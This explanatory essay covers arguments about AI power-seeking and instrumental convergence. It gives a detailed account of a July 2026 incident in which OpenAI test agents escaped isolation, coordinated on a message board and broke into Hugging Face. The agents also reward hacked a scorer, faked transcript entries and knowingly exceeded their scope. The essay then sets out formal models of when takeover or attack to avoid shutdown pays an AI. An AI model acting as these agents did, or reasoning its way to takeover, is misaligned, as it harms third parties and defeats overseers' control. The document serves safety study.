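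Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers would have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, they are making a claim about what the agent cares about and no longer counting states. The second answer seems right to me in substance, since the real world probably offers more variety than an endless dream.

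 But that is a judgement about the agent's values, which the counting argument was supposed to do without.

### Where goals come from

Developers influence a system's goals by choosing the data and rewards, testing the results and discarding systems that behave badly, so the goals are not random. Bales and colleagues describe an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. A subgoal that is useful for most possible goals could therefore be useless for the goals developers produce.

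Thorstad gives the example of someone who meets an old lady and could help, insult, rob or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would make something other than helping the best choice, but nobody concludes from this that a decent person is likely to hurt her.

Language models seem to support this. They first learn by imitating human text, and AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that this gives them broadly human-like goals. But it adds that newer models are also trained with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, regardless of how the model reaches them. Programs that learned board games in a similar way found strategies that no person would have chosen, and this training could make language models behave less like humans.

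One reply is that the random draw represents an observer's ignorance, not a method of training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it this way and leaves open whether real systems will have anything like random goals. The counting argument then applies when training fails. Suppose training has a 95 per cent chance of making a machine prefer an authorised shutdown, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal. In the ten-outcome example, the chance that it favours staying on is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent. That is far below the 90 per cent chance for a machine with a purely random goal, but it could still matter if the machine were very powerful or if developers made many such machines.

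Demand for agents that finish jobs can also make the problem worse than if their goals were drawn at random, because an agent with almost any unfinished job has a reason to stay switched on. But an agent with short-term goals has much less reason to seek lasting control, and developers can reward agents for stopping when told. Finding out which of these influences is stronger requires evidence about the systems themselves, which the counting argument doesn't provide.

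### Keeping options open and taking over

Even an agent with random goals might not behave as Bostrom expected. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would do if she were perfectly rational and her desires were chosen at random. In a single decision between two acts, with no later choices to make, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would make her rich and the other would destroy her.

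Gallow does find three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- She is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose between two prizes, while new desires would make her take the first. If she values the three possible results independently and in the same way, she keeps her desires two times in three.
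- She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later, for the same reason that nine goals in ten favour staying on in the ten-outcome example.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The option that leads to more choices can even be the more dangerous one. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more possible choices.

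*Instrumental Divergence* therefore concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but gives little support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the thesis, accepts that the size of the biases is an open question. Southan, Ward and Semler contest even the bias towards keeping one's goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it. Self-improvement is also doubtful. The legal scholar Peter Salib, a co-author of the AI Frontiers article, points out that an AI could not be sure that a more powerful successor would share its goals, so building one would be as risky for the AI as it is for people.

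Much of the disagreement comes from the word "power". In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish being well placed to achieve one's goal from controlling resources that humanity needs. A chess player who occupies the centre of the board has power only in the first sense. The president of the United States controls enormous resources, but the job would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing think that an advanced AI with goals would try to put itself in a good position to achieve them. Whether this would lead it to seize resources depends on its goals, its abilities and the alternatives. It might prefer to trade with people, especially if it had no body, but it might attack them if they threatened to switch it off. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way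 that threatens humanity's existence.

Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such a position, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. This is consistent with the Russian roulette case, where Sia risks her life to gain further choices, because Tarsney compares being alive with being dead, while Gallow compares acts that affect both survival and what comes after it.

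But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and there may be no general way to say which option gives more power. Tarsney shows this with an example that has ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, with the remaining chance split among the others. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance, since ruling out another would give it only an 11 per cent chance of success. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

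The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything it wants. Such power would appeal to agents with nearly any goal, unless they already expected to do well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The convergence thesis is therefore most informative about very capable systems in a position to dominate, and much less informative about an AI in a world of many competing powers. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever any of them suggested, all of them have complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and will not give way.

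### More than one goal

Money helps with nearly everything and people want it, but few rob banks to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate three claims. The first is that power is useful for many goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore seek some of it. The third is that many will seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third claim would support a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others, because an agent may also care about the people it would harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal, which humans and other evolved agents do not have.

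Thorstad adds that the arguments often describe a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too crude to understand why it shouldn't. Russell imagined an AI told to cure cancer quickly that gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected the plan as causing unnecessary harm.

This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the older arguments assumed, but weaker evidence about what they would do. Mythos 5, for instance, recognised that a real attack would be wrong, then convinced itself to go ahead. Understanding that an act is wrong prevents it only if that understanding still governs what the system does under pressure to finish a task.

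An AI could also have a direct aversion to seeking power, which would stop it even when power would help. Tarsney accepts this but notes that someone who knows nothing about a system's goals has no reason to expect an aversion rather than an attraction. Developers can know more, because they can train for an aversion and test for it, though how far they can trust the result depends on the evidence. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about, so it isn't enough for critics to show that power-seeking is not inevitable.

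### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith includes instrumental goals in a longer argument about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The table adds what each premise mainly depends on.

| Premise | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would bring. | Capability, including the ability to plan |
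| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them. | People's motives |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | The system's motive |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and with severe effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. | The system's motive, with capability and opportunity |
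| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Capability, and how well people resist |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | A judgement about value |

The argument involves capability at the beginning and again when the system tries to overcome human resistance. The third and fourth premises concern the system's motive. They rely on instrumental convergence, which is meant to explain why a flawed objective would so often give the system a reason to seek power, even if the objective has nothing to do with power.

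Because the premises build on one another, the overall probability is the product of each premise's probability given the earlier ones. If the critics' arguments halved the probability of the third premise and left the rest unchanged, they would halve the risk by this route. Carlsmith put the total at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022. These are personal estimates, and both make such a catastrophe less likely than not. They exclude cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves, because the argument counts only power-seeking that comes from problems with the system's own objectives.

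## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what moved the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, so the attack looks like a real case of agents using harmful means to pursue an ordinary goal. The evidence about their motives is unusually good, because the agents wrote down much of their reasoning and outside investigators read some of it.

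### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. The agent is told that it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

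The agents got past that isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

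According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They misused an account at another company and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

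Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. That rate can't be generalised to all agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never used the board. Those that did were usually stuck on an impossible task and already looking for a way to cheat. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent on the day one agent showed there was a way in, so the rise probably came from the new opportunity, with little change in the agents' inclinations.

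### What the investigators could see

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had shut down the research model after the attack, so the researchers couldn't rerun it with one detail changed, such as the message board, to see whether the agents still attacked.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, these redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

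The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Even an accurate reading of an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, as Anthropic found when it investigated its own incidents. The agents' actions are therefore better evidence of why they acted than the reasons they gave, especially when they had to give something up to act.

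### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they concluded from a paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them, even with the right flag, if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent most of their joint work finding ways to deceive that scorer.

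This also explains why they tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, and those the researchers found were all small tests. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer and very rarely about fooling people. But the faked entries could also have misled a person checking the transcripts, whatever the agents intended.

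The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Telling the agents how the scoring worked might have prevented much of the attack, but it would probably not have stopped them from cheating.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They did not have time to check the labels carefully.

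| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels overlap, and each agent has nearly four on average. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records to about 30 per cent. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials fit the idea of an instrumental goal, since access to either could help with many tasks.

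OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online" and comparing the attack to stealing an answer key. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their account fits the timing of the attack better, because the agents could already calculate the flags by then. But the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Most agents were labelled with both motives, which were often hard to tell apart, and OpenAI also mentions attempts to trick the evaluator.

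The agents were reward hacking whether they were looking for an answer key or a way to deceive the scorer. Deceiving the scorer would be the more ambitious aim, because it would help every agent on every task, while an answer key helps only with particular tasks. The agents kept trying for days, and some passed their notes to others before their own runs ended.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents were looking for answer keys. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that another jump of this size in ambition and cooperation could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. The scale of the collaboration supports her concern, but these agents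 were trying to get a test score, and there is no evidence that they wanted lasting control. To maintain a hidden presence, they would need an aim that lasted beyond the test.

### Knowing it was out of scope

The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The researchers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this pattern, so they can't say exactly how common it was. They found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

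One agent declined to take part after deciding the activity was malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fourth objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the third agent dropped the idea.

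These cases show that ethical concerns could affect what the agents did but rarely stopped them from attacking. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

Many other agent failures are less deliberate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, with and without the cause that each report had blamed. Of the 72 incidents that had done real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also serving a live website. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the blamed cause present, and in at most 1 per cent without it. Better warnings would help an agent that has missed a hazard, but would do less to stop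 the Hugging Face attackers, many of which already knew that they were outside their task.

### Difficulty, training and setup

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved. They were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This is strong evidence that being stuck contributed to the attack, although it doesn't explain why the agents responded to an impossible task by breaking into other systems.

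Their training partly explains why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing of the computer environment increased as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time. The training system gave it a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

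OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes invented ways to communicate during training, even without the tool it provided for collaboration. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

A further experiment compared a model's behaviour on ExploitGym tasks under two setups. One used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models during tests. The other used the software and instructions from its coding product, Codex, including directions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary results, the Codex setup could reduce the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold.

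OpenAI gives this ratio but not the rates behind it. If 20 per cent of agents broke into other systems under the test setup (an invented figure), fewer than 0.2 per cent would do so under the production setup. That is a large improvement, but 10,000 agents could still carry out nearly 20 break-ins. If the agents could communicate, one that broke in might show the others how.

Such a large fall makes it unlikely that the model had a fixed aim of breaking into systems, since new instructions would probably not remove such an aim. It also shows that a propensity measured in one setup may be a poor guide to another. But the comparison changed both the software and the instructions, so it doesn't show which caused the fall.

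### A task goal pursued too far

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to pass their test and gave too little weight to anything else. This fits their interest in the scorer and the concentration of unsolved tasks on the board. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* makes the stronger claim that the agents seemed certain that achieving their goal was all that mattered to the grader.

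Some agents put their own task first. One devised an experiment that would have sent the other agents information about the scorer after it submitted its answer. It estimated that a more ambitious version had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own result and would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting.

Several other agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and some runs did end early. Their volunteering is harder to explain if each agent only wanted to pass its own test. But many of them had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them for it, so they had little to lose. One of these agents still had a large budget for further work and was reluctant at first, but it agreed after others pressed it and it decided that its own chances might be close to zero.

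### A habit from training

An agent may also do what worked in training even when it no longer serves its goal. The post *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent* suggests that OpenAI trained groups of agents with a shared reward:

Reward for each agent = number of correct answers in the whole group

Suppose five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of solving their own task (these numbers are invented). Together they can expect 0.5 correct answers. If one agent stops working on its own task and instead gathers information that raises the other four agents' chances to 30 per cent, the group can expect 1.2. With a shared reward, that agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.2. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, that agent's expected reward would fall from 0.1 to zero. Training with a shared reward could therefore teach agents to make such sacrifices,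 and they might continue to do so in a test that scores each of them separately.

OpenAI has not confirmed that it used a shared reward. It says the research model's training covered collaboration, and believes the improvised communication developed from such training. A reply to the post suggests that agents trained to follow a coordinating agent's instructions might make sacrifices simply because another agent told them to. That would explain the volunteers who gave in to pressure, but the agents came up with some of the earliest experiments themselves.

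Experiments on other models support the idea that training matters. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) recreated four steps of the incident in simulation with publicly available models. The models rarely asked other agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers added a sentence telling them that they had been trained to collaborate. Other steps were easier to reproduce, so the behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI's research model.

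In one of these simulations, a model called GLM 5.2 had to fill in missing blood test results from files it couldn't reach. It tried to get round the network restrictions in all 64 runs and expressed reservations about hacking in only two, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that inventing the results would be wrong. GLM 5.2 could evidently apply a moral rule under pressure, but it seldom applied one to hacking. This difference could easily come from training that penalised made-up answers more consistently than unauthorised access. The simulation was simpler than the real incident, and the models often suspected they were in a test. OpenAI's agents had also known they were in one.

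### A wish to help other agents

Some agents helped others even when it did nothing for their own task. They shared discoveries freely, and METR noticed no free riders. Several described their contributions as altruistic in their reasoning. According to an interview with Cotra that the post cites, a few agents stayed to help after solving their own tasks legitimately. Those agents had no score left to gain, so their assigned goal explains their behaviour poorly.

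This wish counts as a motive if it explains what the agents did, even if it came from training. A person who learned generosity as a child can still be generous. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but they lead to different predictions. An agent with only a habit of following requests should stop helping when nobody makes any, while one that wants to help others should look for ways to do so without being asked. Testing this would require running the research model again.

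On present evidence, the assigned task best explains why most agents joined the attack, and training best explains why they turned to hacking and to one another when they got stuck. A wish to help was probably a secondary motive for most and the main one for only a few. It still deserves attention because nobody had asked for it, and because agents that care about one another's success could be harder to use as checks on one another.

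OpenAI's changes to training address the first two explanations most directly. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's expanded grading system also rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives an agent with an impossible task a way to succeed without cheating. But if the graders also lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, training may favour agents that hide it, because an agent that cheats undetected would get more reward than one that honestly fails.

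## How an AI's values set the odds at which hostile action pays

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to fail their tasks, so even a poor chance of fooling the scorer was better than none. An agent that expected to pass honestly would have needed better odds to take the same risk. The same reasoning applies to hostile action, meaning deliberate action by an AI against people to gain power or escape their interference. The chance that such an attempt succeeds depends mostly on the AI's capability and opportunity. The AI's values determine how high that chance must be before it prefers the attempt to cooperation.

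### The threshold

Suppose an AI can either cooperate or attempt a takeover. Let *c* be its utility from cooperating, *s* its utility from succeeding and *f* its utility from failing. Utility is a number for how strongly the AI prefers an outcome, and it doesn't imply any feelings. If the chance of success is *p*, the AI prefers the attempt when

ps + (1 − p)f > c

Subtracting f from both sides gives p(s − f) > c − f. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, dividing by s − f then gives the threshold probability:

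p > (c − f) ÷ (s − f)

The top of the fraction is what the AI loses if it gives up cooperation and fails, and the bottom is the difference in value to the AI between winning and losing. Getting better at hacking raises the AI's chance of success, p, while training that makes it more content with cooperation raises the threshold.

Suppose failure leaves the AI with nothing (f = 0), success gives it everything (s = 1), and cooperation gives it 1 per cent of all resources. The threshold then depends on how the AI values a share of the total.

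| Utility of a share | Utility of 1% of resources | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The share itself | 0.01 | 1% |
| Its square root | 0.1 | 10% |
| Its tenth root | 0.63 | 63% |

All three AIs want more resources and would rank every certain outcome in the same order. But if an attack had a 30 per cent chance of success, the first two would attack and the third would not. The second and third are risk-averse in resources, so they value each additional unit less than the one before.

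An AI may also dislike the act itself, for instance because it involves deceiving or hurting people. If this reduces its utility by *k* whether or not the attempt succeeds, the threshold becomes

p > (c + k − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the square-root AI, an aversion of 0.3 raises the threshold from 10 to 40 per cent. At 0.9 the threshold reaches 100 per cent and hostile action never pays, because even certain success would be no better than cooperating. In general, this happens when the aversion, k, is at least s − c. The tenth-root AI reaches this point at only 0.37, so a weaker aversion is enough for an AI that is already fairly satisfied.

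### Values that lower the threshold, and values that raise it

According to Carlsmith, an AI would have reason to seek power only if it could plan and act on its plans, and if its motivation met two conditions. It must care at least partly about the results of its actions, and it must do so over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time.

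Even then, the incentives must favour the attempt. Carlsmith divides them into the AI's satisfaction with its best peaceful option (c), its ambition for the power on offer (s), its inhibition about what it would have to do (k), and its aversion to failure (f).

His example is an employee who could steal 10 million dollars by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose she values her present life at 5, a successful theft at 8 and failure at −10, and her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of either outcome of the theft by 1 (the utilities are invented). Her threshold for stealing is a 16/18, or 89 per cent, chance of success, so she stays honest. If she learns that the company is about to dismiss her, and the value of staying honest falls to −3, her threshold drops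 to 44 per cent and she steals, even though her skill and her conscience are unchanged.

An AI with no property or legal protection, and no prospect of either, is in a similar position because it loses little by failing. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that enslaving AI systems would give them a powerful incentive to start a civil war. Mistreatment could also leave an AI with a grievance. If it wanted to hurt people, it would gain from the attack itself, which would make k negative. For the square-root AI, a k of −0.05 would halve the threshold to 5 per cent.

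Wanting unlimited resources lowers the odds of success at which hostile action becomes worthwhile for an AI, because people can offer only a small part of what it could take. An AI that wants one well-run server gains almost nothing from owning a million. A long time horizon also lowers the required odds, because permanent control is worth far more to an AI that cares about the next thousand years than to one that cares only about this afternoon.

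Fear of shutdown can raise or lower the threshold. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have neglected the possibility that an AI will see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. But a failed attack would probably also end in shutdown, so an AI that fears shutdown has more to lose by attacking. Suppose the square-root AI suffers an extra loss of 1 if people shut it down, and that a failed attack always leads to shutdown. If there is a 95 per cent chance that people will shut it down even if it cooperates, its threshold falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent. If that chance is only 20 per cent, the threshold instead rises to 45 per cent. Fear of shutdown therefore makes an AI more dangerous mainly when cooperation offers it little protection. The same applies to fear of retraining, since an AI with new goals will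 no longer pursue the old ones.

Strong moral aims can also make a takeover more or less attractive to an AI, depending on whether they mainly concern the state of the world or what the AI may do to change it. An AI that believes people are committing a great wrong may place a low value on cooperating with them and see taking over as a duty. Training could produce such an aim by accident, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that interprets "harmlessness" as minimising harm even in the distant future. But an AI that takes honesty and other people's choices seriously has a strong aversion to the deception and force that a takeover would require.

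Developers can work on the AI's values and its options together. Societies prevent crime by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong, and few people could safely be trusted with unlimited power. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI have focused too much on extremes, such as an AI that would behave well with any amount of power, or security that would work no matter what the AI wanted.

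### Paying a cautious AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them to cooperate. Developers would still try to give an AI good goals, and the training is meant as a safeguard in case they fail. An AI that ended up wanting to make paperclips would then prefer a modest, fairly safe income to a gamble for control of the universe.

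Paying an AI to cooperate would be prohibitively expensive if the AI were not risk-averse. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, would cooperate only if promised more than half the universe. It would have little reason to believe that promise, and that much wealth might help it take the rest.

Forethought therefore recommends a utility function that levels off as wealth (*w*, in dollars) rises:

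Utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here α sets the degree of risk aversion, and Forethought uses 0.01 as its main example. Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised, and otherwise it will get nothing. A promised payment of about 394 dollars is enough to make it cooperate. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, this payment is equivalent to an ongoing wage of about 10 cents a day.

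If both a failed attack and a broken promise leave the AI with nothing, its threshold is the chance of payment multiplied by the utility of the payment. The table applies this to other amounts.

| Payment | Threshold if the AI trusts the offer 51% | Threshold if it trusts the offer 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | 9% |
| $100 | 32% | 57% |
| $394 | 50% | 88% |
| $1,000 | 51% | 90% |

Offering the AI more than a few hundred dollars makes almost no difference to the threshold. The threshold can never exceed the AI's confidence that the offer will be honored, so a reputation for keeping promises matters more than a larger payment. Because the sums are small, a company can build a long record of paying them. Forethought also suggests public commitments, honesty policies and charitable trusts with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests.

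The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. With α ten thousand times smaller, the AI would be nearly indifferent to risk in everyday gambles, but about 3.94 million dollars would still buy its cooperation. That comes to roughly 1,000 dollars a day, which Forethought thinks a very capable AI's work would easily cover. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because with α at 0.1 the AI would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars.

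Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs could still do bold work. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that reward them for taking risks with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AIs. Developers could also pay an AI to reveal that its goals are wrong, by letting it spend a sum however it likes and watching what it buys. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, they could promise to pay later. In the example above, if the AI had to wait five years, the sum would rise from $394 to about $633.

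#### Whether the training would hold

The most serious doubt is whether an AI that is cautious with small sums would also be cautious when given a chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but nobody can safely test how an AI would act with a real opportunity to seize power.

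An AI with large ambitions might also fake caution until developers released it. Forethought replies that risk aversion may be simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such a plan. In one earlier experiment, 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Training also doesn't have to produce the right goal, as full alignment would require, because even an AI that wants to make paperclips is fairly safe if it is cautious enough about resources. None of this shows that a model which learned caution early would keep it through the rest of a long training run.

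Forethought argues that an AI could consistently prefer a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Nobody could exploit this preference through a series of trades, and facing the same gamble many times gives the AI no reason to change its mind. The argument shows that even a clever AI need not reason its way out of the preference, but it doesn't show that a trained AI will keep it.

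#### Rival offers and fear of disaster

If 394 dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, a criminal or a hostile AI might try to outbid the developer. Risk aversion gives some protection, because a larger offer can't make up for a lack of trust. An AI that thinks the developer has a 51 per cent chance of paying and a stranger at most 50 per cent will refuse the stranger, even if the stranger offers the whole universe. But this protection disappears if the AI comes to trust the stranger more than the developer, so a developer that cheats its AIs would risk losing it.

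A cautious AI might also decide that people are the danger and take over to prevent a disaster. Forethought argues that such an AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and could use its wages to soften one. This argument holds only if the AI expects to receive and spend its wages even during the disaster. If it thinks this is 90 per cent likely, it will follow instructions that make disaster up to about ten times as likely. To follow an instruction that multiplied a tiny risk by a thousand, it would need to be 99.9 per cent sure.

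Forethought accepts that an AI whose only value was human welfare might refuse such instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unrestricted welfare maximisation.

A cautious AI may cooperate for years, then attack once its chance of success passes its threshold of, say, 90 per cent. Forethought doesn't claim otherwise, but proposes using that time, and the AIs' paid work, to make their more powerful successors safe. How much this helps depends on how long the period lasts and whether developers use it well.

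### When success is almost certain

An AI with what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" is strong enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. Having so many easy options removes most of its reasons for restraint. It hardly needs to consider failure, so f stops mattering. It is also likely to find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, which makes k small. An AI that refused to kill anyone, for example, might gain control by persuading officials or buying companies.

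The condition for attacking is then that s − k exceeds c. Suppose that cooperation is worth 0.98 to the AI, a takeover is worth 1 and the AI has no scruples about attacking. If f is zero, the threshold is 98 per cent, so an AI with a 99.9 per cent chance of success would attack even though a takeover is worth only 0.02 more than cooperation. At those odds, we can predict a takeover from the weak claim that power is useful for most goals, but we could predict very little from it if the chance of success were 50 per cent.

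Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if capabilities rose very quickly. He doesn't think this is certain, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be working on security and rival developers would have powerful systems of their own. But if people rely on AIs to restrain one another, the AIs might cooperate against people or each stop obeying independently. He expects that, by default, humanity will reach a point where its safety depends on AIs not wanting power, on people limiting what AIs can do, or on both.

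### The danger of arbitrary shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how patience and the risk of shutdown affect the choice. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period until people shut it down, which happens with a fixed probability *q* per period. It can instead attack. In Saklakov's model an attack always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown for good, but it costs the AI that period's reward and a further amount *C*. If γ is again the relative value of a reward one period later, the two options are worth

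Cooperating: 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − q))

Attacking: γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 periods' reward and an attack is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of attacking. The AI therefore attacks if C is below 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it attacks only if C is below 3.74. With γ at 0.5, it would not attack even if C were zero and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent, because it gives too little weight to future reward. When C is zero, attacking is worth more than cooperating if γ exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + √q), where q is the chance of shutdown per period. This threshold is about 0.91 when q is 1 per cent.

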